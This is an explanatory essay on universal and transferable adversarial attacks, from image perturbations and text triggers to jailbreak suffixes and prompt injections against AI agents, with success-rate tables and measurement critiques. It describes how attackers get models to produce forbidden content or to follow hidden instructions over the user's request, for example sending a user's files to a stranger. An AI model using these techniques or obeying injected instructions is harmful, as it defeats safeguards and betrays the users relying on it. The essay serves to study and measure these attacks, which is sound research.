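# Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks as Evidence of Shared Exploits Across Minds

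## What are universal and transferable attacks, and what would a shared exploit be?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately built to make a system give a wrong or unintended response. The system may be a program that labels photographs, a chatbot or a person. Research on the subject grew quickly after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes a viewer would hardly notice could make image-recognition programs mislabel photographs. Unexpectedly, an image altered to fool one program could also fool a second program trained on different pictures. Researchers say an attack transfers when it is built against one system (the source) and also works on another (the target).

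An attack that depends on an accident in a single program should fail on other programs. If it also works on another, the two probably share a weakness. Transfer is therefore of interest beyond computer security, because it raises the question of whether the same weakness exists in other programs of the same kind, in humans, or perhaps in anything that reasons.

### The panda and the gibbon

The standard example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which tested GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers by repeatedly correcting the program on labelled examples. Goodfellow and his colleagues added a pattern that looks like faint static to a photograph of a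 panda. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but the network labelled it a gibbon.

The attack turns the method of training around. During training, a program computes a cost J, which measures how far the network's output lies from the correct label, and adjusts the parameters to bring the cost down. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to push the cost up. For every pixel value the attacker works out which direction, brighter or darker, raises the cost, and then moves all of them by the same small step ε:

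η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and η the pattern the attacker adds. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Changing one pixel by that amount has little effect, but the attack changes many pixels, and all the changes push the output in the same direction. In the simplest case, where a system takes a weighted sum of n input values with weights of average size m, the sum shifts by εmn, so an invisible change can do more damage when the image has more pixels. The effects of random static of the same strength mostly cancel out.

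Researchers nearly always limit how much an attacker may change the input. The panda attack limits the largest change to any one value (the "max norm"). Another common limit, on the ℓ₂ norm, caps the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, which lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, explains that the limit is there so that the experimenter still knows the right answer, and calls it a misconception that the purpose is to keep the attack invisible. A panda photograph with small changes is still a photograph of a panda, so the original label is still correct and nobody has to check it. Without a limit, an attacker could paste in a picture of a gibbon, and "gibbon" would then be the correct answer.

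Researchers keep adversarial changes small for convenience in the lab, but the definition doesn't require it. Goodfellow counts an unedited phone photo of an apple in a mesh bag as adversarial. The photo was taken on purpose to confuse a vision system, which tagged it only as "material". Attacks on chatbots usually add or rearrange words, since there are no pixels to change.

### What the attacker knows

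The panda calculation needs the network's parameters. Researchers call an attack with this full access "white box". An attacker with less access may only be able to send inputs to the target and read its answers, which sometimes include probabilities and sometimes only the final label. An attacker with no access to the target must build the attack on another system and hope that it transfers. The term "black box" covers both of these cases, and Goodfellow complains that authors use it inconsistently.

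An attacker who can query the target can train a copy to imitate its answers and then attack the copy. The attack transfers better as the copy gets closer to the target, but its success is only weak evidence that independent systems share weaknesses, because the attacker has made the copy resemble the target. An attack that succeeds without any contact with the target is much better evidence. It is also the only kind available when this method is used on humans, since nobody can run the panda calculation on a brain.

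Attackers also differ in what they want. An untargeted attack succeeds if the system makes any mistake, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it makes a particular one. Goodfellow's example of a targeted attack is an intruder at a face-recognition lock, who has to be mistaken for someone with access rather than for just anybody.

### Two meanings of "universal"

The static in the panda picture suits that picture. To fool the network about a photograph of a bus, the attacker has to run the calculation again. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single pattern could do the job for almost any photograph, and found one for each of the six networks they tried. Write k̂(x) for the label that a network gives to image x. A pattern v is universal for that network if

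‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ and P( k̂(x + v) ≠ k̂(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The left-hand condition caps the size of the pattern at ξ. In the experiments with the max norm, ξ was 10, while the largest pixel value in a typical image is around 250. The right-hand condition requires the label to change for at least a share 1 − δ of natural images. The share of labels that change is called the fooling rate. It counts every change of label, including those where the pattern corrects the label of a photograph the network had misclassified.

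"Universal" here means that one pattern works on many photographs given to the same network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried each pattern on the other five networks, found that it often still had some effect, and called such patterns "doubly universal". An attack can have one of these properties without the other. A change tailored to one photograph might fool twenty networks, while a phrase that works on one chatbot whatever the request might do nothing to another. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, name the two properties separately. They study strings of nonsense that get a language model to comply with a forbidden request when a user adds them to it. If a string optimised for one request also works with others on the same model, they call this intra-model transfer; if it works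 on a different model, they call it inter-model transfer. They measure the attack success rate, which is the number of requests on which a string works divided by the number on which they tried it. The plainer usage is "universal" for one attack that works on many inputs and "transfer" for one attack that works on many systems.

AI companies follow that habit, which readers of their announcements can easily miss. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a language model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably defeats the safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain". It may be a general strategy, even an automated one, and need not be a fixed phrase. The study tested for universal jailbreaks by asking attackers to extract answers to ten forbidden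 questions from one guarded system; *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used eight. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) contrasts narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one specific behaviour, with universal ones, which unblock a whole class. A severity scale that Anthropic drafted soon afterwards uses "universality" as another name for the number of distinct tasks on which a technique works. OpenAI uses the term similarly in its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), which offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a preset biosafety challenge.

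None of these tests requires the attack to work on another company's model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. That finding concerns how broadly attacks work on a single product, so it doesn't show whether the same attack would work on different minds.

### Exploits, and the need for an independent standard

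An exploit is an input that leads a mind to an answer or choice that is wrong by a standard independent of the input's effect. An exploit has to succeed, whereas an adversarial example only has to be intended to cause a mistake. Goodfellow insists that adversarial examples can fail, because otherwise the error rate on them would be 100 percent by definition. An exploit also doesn't have to be designed, so an illusion that occurs in nature would qualify.

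Exploits are judged against an independent standard because good arguments change minds too. Suppose someone believes that 91 is prime until a friend points out that 7 times 13 is 91. Later, a stranger uses a slick but faulty proof to persuade the same person that 97 is not prime. The two changes of mind may feel the same to that person, but arithmetic shows that the first corrected an error and the second introduced one. If an exploit were defined as any input with a strong or surprising effect, both would count, and so would any sound proof that had such an effect.

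The standard cannot be human opinion either, at least when people are among the minds being tested. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that if an error were simply a departure from the human answer, no adversarial example could exist for humans. For photographs, they treat the label people gave the unaltered image as correct and assume that the change is too small to alter what the picture shows. They concede that this is philosophically awkward, since a doctored image is probably no longer a picture of any real scene. The standard is still workable because the label was fixed before the attack began.

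Jailbreaks are judged by a different kind of standard. Sharma and colleagues specified in advance which content their system should block, so a forbidden answer is an error under rules that the attack did not change. But those rules are company policy, not facts about the world. Another company could set different rules, and the same reply could then be a failure in one model and acceptable in the other. Jailbreaks are therefore evidence that a trick can defeat trained restraint in several systems, but they don't show that it can lead those systems to false beliefs. On contested moral questions there may be no agreed standard, and it is then hard to tell whether someone has been manipulated or just disagrees with the person judging them.

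The definition includes a trivial kind of exploit. A perfect forgery will deceive any sensible judge who has nothing else to go on, but this shows a lack of information rather than a flaw in how the judges think. The panda case is more troubling because the picture still contains everything needed for the right answer.

A shared exploit is a single exploit that works on two or more minds. If two chatbots each fall for a different nonsense string, both are exploitable, but they don't yet share an exploit. Whether an exploit "works" on both also depends on the test. An altered image of a panda might lead one network to answer "gibbon" and another to answer "bucket". An untargeted test, which accepts any wrong answer, would count that as a shared failure, but two networks that both answer "gibbon" are much better evidence of a common cause.

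### How independent are two minds?

How much a shared exploit shows depends on how different the two minds are. The smallest difference is between two networks with the same design and training data that started training from different random numbers. Differences in architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of a network's layers, are larger, and differences in training data are larger still. Szegedy and colleagues tested all three. To test the effect of training data, they split 60,000 handwritten digits into halves and trained networks on each. Attacks still transferred between networks trained on different halves, though they were much weaker. A larger difference is in the learning method. Attacks built on neural networks can also fool decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no questions. The next largest differences are between systems from different developers, and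 the largest are between species, where one of the minds is a brain.

These differences are hard to rank neatly, and two systems can be more alike than they appear. Two halves of one collection have no picture in common, but the same people gathered and cleaned both. Rival companies train language models on much of the same public text. Even a person and an image classifier have something in common, because the classifier learned from labels that people supplied. They differ greatly in other respects. The eye sees sharply only near the centre of its gaze, and the visual cortex has many more feedback connections than forward ones, whereas signals in the networks that Elsayed and colleagues used run forward only.

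### Three claims, from modest to sweeping

The similar-models claim is that separately trained AI models of the same general kind share exploits. Experiments can test this directly, but measured transfer rates vary widely, so it is still unclear how often the claim holds and for which pairs of models.

The people-and-models claim is that some exploits work on both people and AI models. Experiments can test this too, but there are fewer results so far and they are harder to interpret. Elsayed and colleagues found that images built to fool neural networks could also sway people who saw them for less than a tenth of a second. This supports the claim for brief glances, but the study didn't test careful thought.

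The all-minds claim is that at least one exploit works on every possible mind, including minds that nobody has built. Anyone making the claim has to say whether a system that gives the same answer to every input counts as a mind, since no input can change its answer. Examples of vulnerable minds cannot prove the claim, however many there are, because a single mind that resists every exploit would refute it.

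Even if every mind has some weakness, the all-minds claim does not follow, because there may be no single weakness that every mind shares. An example with three imaginary minds and three inputs shows this.

| | Mind A | Mind B | Mind C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | errs | errs | answers correctly |
| Input 2 | answers correctly | errs | errs |
| Input 3 | errs | answers correctly | errs |

Each mind in the table has two exploits, and each pair of minds shares one: input 1 works on A and B, input 2 on B and C, and input 3 on A and C. But no input works on all three, so no row reads "errs" all the way across. Finding an exploit in every column therefore doesn't show that any single exploit works on every mind, just as everyone can have a mother without one woman being everyone's mother.

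Attackers can search for an input that defeats several minds at once. Elsayed and colleagues cite evidence that an image optimised to fool five networks is more likely to fool a sixth, but it may still fail on the sixth or any other new mind. Researchers can test an input on every mind in a fixed set of existing ones. They could never finish testing it on all possible minds, so only a proof could show that it defeats them all.

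## How often does one attack work on many separately trained models?

The similar-models claim is the easiest of the three to test, but after a decade of experiments, published transfer rates still range from 0 to nearly 100 percent. Some of this variation reflects real differences between attacks and models. One faint pattern can disrupt many image classifiers, while a nonsense string that defeats a small chatbot usually has little effect on a large one from another company. The rest comes from differences in how studies count, and several well-known rates are lower when counted more strictly.

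### One pattern for every photograph

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues searched for a universal pattern v using an algorithm that requires a size limit ξ and a target fooling rate 1 − δ. The algorithm starts with a blank pattern (v = 0) and a set of photographs (10,000 in the main experiments, about ten per category), then goes through the photographs one at a time.

1. Add v to the photograph xᵢ. If the label already changes, leave v alone and go on to the next photograph.
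2. If the label stays the same, find the smallest extra change Δvᵢ that tips the photograph into another label, meaning the shortest r for which k̂(xᵢ + v + r) ≠ k̂(xᵢ).
3. Add Δvᵢ to v. If the sum is now larger than ξ, replace it with the nearest pattern that is within the limit. Under the max norm this just means cutting every value back to between −10 and +10.
4. After the last photograph, work out the fooling rate on the whole set. If it is still below 1 − δ, go through the set again.

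A correction for one photograph can undo the effect on an earlier one, so the algorithm makes several passes. It may never stop, because a network might have no universal pattern. On 50,000 new photographs, the max-norm patterns for the six networks changed between 77.8 and 93.7 percent of the labels. Just 500 photographs, fewer than one per category, were enough to produce a pattern that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30 percent of new images. Shuffling the photographs gave a different pattern each time, with almost no overlap between any two, so a network has many universal perturbations.

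The table shows each pattern's fooling rate, in percent, on the other five networks. Each row is the network the pattern came from, and each column is the network it was tested on.

| Source | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 73.5 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| VGG-16 | 73.1 | 78.3 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 55.8 | 63.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 | 50.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 |
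| GoogLeNet | 39.8 | 39.2 | 45.5 | 78.9 | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 93.3 | 74.0 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 48.4 | 71.8 | 93.7 |

The pattern built on VGG-19 fooled every other network on more than 53 percent of the photographs. The average fooling rate across all thirty pairs of different networks is about 52 percent, compared with 84 percent when a pattern is tested on the network it was built on. Patterns transfer better between networks with similar designs. VGG-16 and VGG-19 have nearly the same design, and a pattern built on either works almost as well on the other.

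All six networks were trained on the same labelled photographs, ImageNet, so the table shows the effect of changing the architecture but not the data. In *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri and Garg (2017) tested the reverse case by trying universal patterns built on ImageNet networks on networks of the same architecture trained on Places-205, a collection of photographs of scenes. The fooling rate fell substantially, by 19 percentage points for VGG-16, 25 for GoogLeNet and 30 for CaffeNet (whose Places-205 version also had a slightly different design), but a good part of the effect remained.

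Mopuri and Garg also made patterns without any photographs, by searching for static that activates every layer of a network as strongly as possible. These patterns lost only 4, 6 and 19 points on the move to Places-205, but they also started from lower fooling rates. The one for VGG-16 started at 47 percent, compared with 78 percent for the ordinary universal pattern, so the ordinary one probably still fooled the network on more photographs after its larger drop.

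More recent work on images has moved to CLIP encoders, which learn by matching pictures from the web with their captions. Many chatbots use such an encoder to read pictures. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) built a single pattern against a pool of 16, 32 or 64 encoders. At each step, the method picks a few encoders, favouring those that the current pattern fools least, and adjusts the pattern to work better on them. The finished pattern also worked on encoders outside the pool, on photographs from other collections, and on chatbots that caption pictures or answer questions about them. Patterns built with larger pools transferred better.

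This is strong evidence that image encoders share exploits and that an extensive search can find them. It is weaker evidence of how often an attack built on one model happens to work on another, because the search used dozens of models related to the target. The pattern also only makes a system misread a picture, whereas images built to make a chatbot break its rules often fail to transfer.

### Trigger words

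Universal attacks also exist for text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short sequences that would push a model towards a chosen wrong answer when placed in front of any input. Their search started from a sequence such as "the the the" and replaced each word in turn with the candidate that most raised the probability of the wrong answer, averaged over a batch of examples.

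One of their target models labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews cut its accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 percent, and a different three-word trigger cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6 to 23.6 percent. Longer triggers lowered accuracy more. On positive reviews, it fell to 46 percent with one word and to 13 percent with ten.

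Wallace and colleagues barred the search from using words that express an opinion. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, repeated the experiment without this restriction, and their results show why it matters. Their optimised trigger reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 91 to 9 percent, but the best of a random sample of words reduced it to 11 percent, and writing "bad bad bad" reduced it to 38. A review that now opens with "pointless" and "lifeless" has arguably become more negative, so its original label may no longer be correct, and it is doubtful that the model made a mistake.

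The clearest transfer result comes from natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Wallace and colleagues searched for one-word triggers using two models, then tested them on a third that represents words differently. On examples where the second sentence does follow, putting "nobody" in front of it cut accuracy from about 89 percent to 0.03 and 0.15 percent on the two source models, and from 90.9 to 0.5 percent on the third. Negation may explain some of this, since "nobody" can turn a true statement into a denial, but it does not explain why "championship" also left all three models below 1 percent.

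The triggers were less effective on other classes of example. When the second sentence contradicted the first, the five best triggers lowered the three models' accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average. Transfer was also less consistent when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. In reading comprehension, where the model must pick out the passage that answers a question, a trigger for "why" questions produced the attacker's exact answer 32 percent of the time on its source model and between 14 and 50 percent on three other models. A trigger for "who" questions succeeded 48 percent of the time on its source model and between 4 and 22 percent on the same three.

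As with the ImageNet networks, the models within each task had learned from the same examples, so they were not fully independent. Wallace and colleagues found that their triggers for the inference task matched known quirks of its dataset, which may help explain why the attacks transferred.

### The jailbreak suffixes of 2023

Zou and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to chatbots in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They ran an automated search on the freely downloadable models Vicuna and Guanaco to find jailbreak suffixes, which are nonsense strings that a user adds to a forbidden request. They then tried the suffixes on commercial chatbots with 388 requests not used in the search. The table gives success rates in percent.

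| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The often-quoted bottom row gives the attacker four chances at each request. The third row comes closer to measuring whether one fixed string works on many models, and its figures are lower, from 2 to 47 percent. PaLM-2 was at a disadvantage even in that row, because its replies varied from run to run. Zou and colleagues therefore checked eight replies to each request and counted the attack as successful if any one of them was harmful.

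Transfer to GPT-3.5 is also weak evidence that one attack works on separately trained models. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes it partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks on copies are known to transfer well. Zou and colleagues raise this point and suggest building similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether attacks would then succeed more often on those models. They also suspect that a separate content filter protected Claude in some of their tests. However, the suffixes sometimes worked on PaLM-2 and Claude 1, which came from other companies, and Zou and colleagues suggest that some such transfer may be normal among language models trained on similar text.

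Later attempts with the same method have generally found less transfer. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes built on another open model, Llama 2, succeeded 15.5 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and 17.0 percent on GPT-4. Both rates exceed the 9 percent on Llama 2 itself, which the paper cites as a sign of weaknesses common to many architectures. A simpler explanation is that Llama 2 was the hardest of these models to attack. In Zou and colleagues' earlier tests, GPT-4 complied with 8 percent of requests without any suffix, so the attack may not account for all of the 17 percent.

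### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) made the most direct challenge in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They rebuilt suffixes using the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco and tried them on 13 open models. They measured how much the suffixes increased each model's harmful replies compared with the bare request, using a separate model trained to recognise harmful content as the judge. The suffixes worked on some models, such as MPT-7B-Chat, and failed on others. The average increase was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B.

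The method of safety training made the biggest difference. Suffixes hardly ever transferred to the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling models. These had gone through preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, while the others had mostly learned to refuse by imitating examples, a method called fine-tuning. Suffixes didn't transfer reliably even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

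This difference did not show up in ordinary safety tests. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base model of Llama2-7B-Chat to imitate the Chat version's replies. Across five sets of plain harmful requests, the imitator gave harmful replies 0.2 percent of the time, compared with 1.0 percent for the preference-trained Starling. Yet adversarial suffixes easily got harmful replies from it. Since the imitator and the Chat model share a base, the difference between them must come from later training, but they differ in both the amount and the method of safety training.

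Some of the "failures to transfer" in this study are failures to find a working attack at all. Suffixes built directly on Llama2-13B-Chat raised harmful replies on that same model by only 4 points on average, so there was little effect to transfer to other models. Meade and colleagues don't rule out that some string might defeat every preference-trained model, but they found that this search, run for up to a day at a time, doesn't reliably find one. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little to GPT-4. The 2023 results were therefore real, but they came from a favourable set of targets.

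### How counting inflates the rate

Some judging programs check only for refusal phrases and count every other reply as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored them in three ways. One attack, which translates the request into a language that was rare in the model's training data, succeeded 96.0 percent of the time by the refusal-phrase count but 2.7 percent of the time when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. The refusal-phrase count was higher because it included replies that just translated the request back into English, as 31 of Vicuna's 50 final replies did.

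The judges also differ in more than strictness. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, recorded a 62.7 percent success rate for the translation attack and 0 percent for an attack based on fictional scenes. The language-model judge recorded 37.3 percent for the latter. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for individual replies, so we can't tell from their figures which judge is right.

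Lenient judging inflates transfer rates more than it inflates success rates on the source model. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, evolved jailbreaks against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models and replayed them on the other three. Counting every reply that was not a refusal, as the first version of the study did, made success rates two to three times too high on the source and 6 to 16 times too high on other generations. The revised version, from November 2026, also requires the reply to be harmful, which lowers transfer rates to between 1.4 and 7.9 percent. These figures still depend on the judge. A larger model also classified as harmful 34 of 46 replies that the first judge had labeled harmful, and the two judges' labels agreed only weakly overall.

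A little arithmetic shows why weak attacks gain most. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The measured rate is

measured rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose the judge counts every real success (s = 1) but also counts one failure in ten as a success (f = 0.1). An attack that works half the time then scores 55 percent, which is close enough. But transferred attacks usually have low success rates, and one that works 2 percent of the time scores 11.8 percent, nearly six times its true rate.

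If f also differs from model to model, two equally safe models can get quite different scores. For reasons like this, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They say two rates are comparable only if both measure the same thing and measure it accurately.

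Repeated attempts are a common way to break the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under a new drug against three-year survival under the old one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, ninety attempts give a success rate of about 60 percent, even though the attack is no stronger. Nguyen and colleagues showed that the same problem arises without any attack. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each. Counting refusal phrases gave at least one success for every request, and using a language model as the judge gave at least one for half of them. A study that tries an attack ten times on a new model should therefore also try the unaltered request ten times.

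Measured transfer rates also depend on the target model. In the same experiments, Vicuna answered 24 percent of requests with no attack added, by the language-model judge's standard, while Llama 2 and Qwen3-8B answered none. A transfer test on Vicuna, a popular target for years, can therefore count about a quarter of requests as successes even if the attack has no effect. Meade and colleagues corrected for this by measuring the increase over the success rate without the attack.

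### Measurements on current models

Recent studies have mostly turned from jailbreaks to prompt injection, which targets AI agents. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for instance to read and answer a user's email. The attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, and succeeds if the agent follows them instead of doing what the user asked. Prompt injection suits the present question better than jailbreaking because what counts as a failure depends on more than company policy. An agent that sends its user's files to a stranger has plainly done the wrong thing, and a program can often check whether it sent them.

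In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used the 2023 search method to build injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. They then tried the injections unchanged on seven other models. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Target | Injection built for one task | Injection built for many tasks |
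|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

Hofer and colleagues had already discarded the injections that never worked on the source model, so those failures don't explain the low figures at the bottom. A good part of the effect carried over within the Qwen family, even to a model with almost sixty times as many parameters, but almost none carried over to models outside the family.

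A different method worked on GPT-5 in just under 5 percent of runs. In this method, one language model writes injections in ordinary English and revises them after seeing how the target responds. With four separate rounds of attack, the method succeeded at least once on 30 percent of the task combinations. GPT-5 can therefore be exploited, but the strings that defeat Qwen3-4B hardly ever work on it.

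This second method relied on a language model to judge each attempt along the way, and that judge illustrates the inflation described above. Of the attacks on Qwen3-4B that it judged successful, 52 percent had worked. On GPT-5, where real successes were rarer, only 29 percent had.

Attacks also transferred between models from the same developer in another study, though very unevenly. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tested attacks that lie dormant in an assistant's long-term memory. Attacks built on GPT-5-mini were replayed unchanged on GPT-5, with several kinds of memory system. Success fell from 80 to 70 percent with one system and from 85 percent to zero with another. The two models were the same in both cases, so a transfer rate can depend on the surrounding software as much as on the models. The study attributes the difference to some memory systems accepting an attack only if its format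 is exactly right, and the right format has to be worked out for each model.

*Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model by trial and error to write injections against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. This attacker succeeded against Terra on 45 percent of tasks within ten attempts. With no further training, it succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in the same family, on 2.9 percent of tasks at the first attempt and 7.3 percent within ten. This is a looser kind of transfer than the others, because the attacker could write a new text every time. The result shows that skill at attacking carries over a little, but it doesn't identify any single exploit that the two models share.

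Attacks in plain language can transfer better than nonsense strings. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) used made-up conversations that lead up to a forbidden request. It replayed the 40 that had done the most harm on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, word for word on commercial models. They transferred at high rates to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 and to Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Only 7 of the 40 worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and only 6 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Counting only replies with the highest harm score, those numbers fall to 3 and 2. The 40 were the most harmful attacks from a much larger search, so a typical attack's transfer rate can't be inferred from these results.

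The broadest comparison comes from a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. The organisers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models, including each attack's original target, and on two more. The success rate ranged from 2.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53 percent on Qwen3 VL 235B. These rates are far above those in the contest itself, where the highest rate for any model was 8.5 percent, because every replayed attack had already worked on at least one model.

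Attacks in the contest transferred more easily in some directions than in others. The 44 replayed attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus and 1 percent worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ball and colleagues found the same pattern with nonsense suffixes, which transferred more easily from the better-defended Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5 than the other way. A single average transfer rate therefore hides how much the result depends on which model the attacker started from.

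Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to beat strong safety training must exploit something fundamental in the way models follow instructions. The figures fit that idea, but they could also arise because an attack good enough to beat the hardest target is likely to beat easier ones, whether or not the models share a weakness. The contestants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated transfer.

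Still, the contest leaves little doubt that leading models from different companies share some exploits. At least 44 percent of the attacks that beat Opus, or at least 19 separate texts, also worked on any given rival. Any one text may not have beaten them all, because each model could fall to a different half of the 44, as with the three imaginary minds and three inputs. The nearest thing to a universal attack in the contest was a group of 63 nearly identical successful texts, which between them worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. One contestant wrote all 63 with slight changes in wording, so they are evidence of one template that works widely rather than one fixed input.

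## Why would separately trained models fail in the same way?

Separately trained networks have no parameters in common, so any weakness they share must have another common source. That could be the data, the architecture, the training method or, for some newer models, text generated by another model. The best-known explanation starts with the data.

### Patterns that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do predict the label. Training rewards a classifier for being right on average, so it will use any pattern that helps. People use some of these patterns too, such as ears or a tail. Others are too faint for people to notice, or look like noise. On this view, the static in the panda photograph changes the network's answer because it contains faint patterns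 that go with gibbons.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. Suppose there are two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over images. The feature is also robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the size limit allows:

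E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is one that predicts the label in ordinary photographs but that a small change to the image can reverse.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and alter it slightly so that an ordinary network labels it "cat".
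2. File the altered photograph under "cat". To a person, the whole new collection looks mislabelled.
3. Train a new network on this collection, then test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The alterations must have carried information about real cats, because the new network could classify ordinary photographs even though it was trained on wrong labels. When the experimenters chose those labels at random, it classified 63.3 percent of the photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 percent for a network trained in the usual way and 10 percent for guessing. In a stricter version, each class always received the same wrong label, so every dog might be labeled a cat. A network that learned from visible shapes would then call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing, but the new network still scored 43.7 percent.

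The same experiment also tests why attacks transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a relabelled dataset they had built with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned the most from this dataset were also fooled most often by attacks built on the ResNet-50. Five architectures is a small sample, but the result is what we would expect if attacks transfer because networks learn the same non-robust features.

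### Bugs and shortcuts

Part of the relabelling result may arise because altering a dog image so that a network classifies it as a cat also adds faint traces of the features people use to recognise cats. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 percent accuracy in the version with random labels. They can't explain the result in the stricter version, where visible features count against the right answer.

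Some adversarial examples exploit accidents of a single network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks to fool one network while ten others of the same design still answered correctly. These attacks worked 98.6 percent of the time on their source network but only 0.8 percent of the time on a newly trained one. Standard attacks of the same size worked 99.6 and 52.1 percent of the time, respectively. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment. A new network trained on standard attacks classified 23.7 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, while one trained on the non-transferring attacks classified only 2.5 percent correctly, well below chance.

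Such accidents can happen even when the data contain no fragile patterns. Nakkiran trained a network to tell black squares from white ones, with a tenth of the examples mislabelled. A simple classifier could have withstood very large changes to the squares, and the network was also robust early in training. But as it went on to fit the mislabelled examples, it became so fragile that tiny changes to the squares could reverse almost all its answers.

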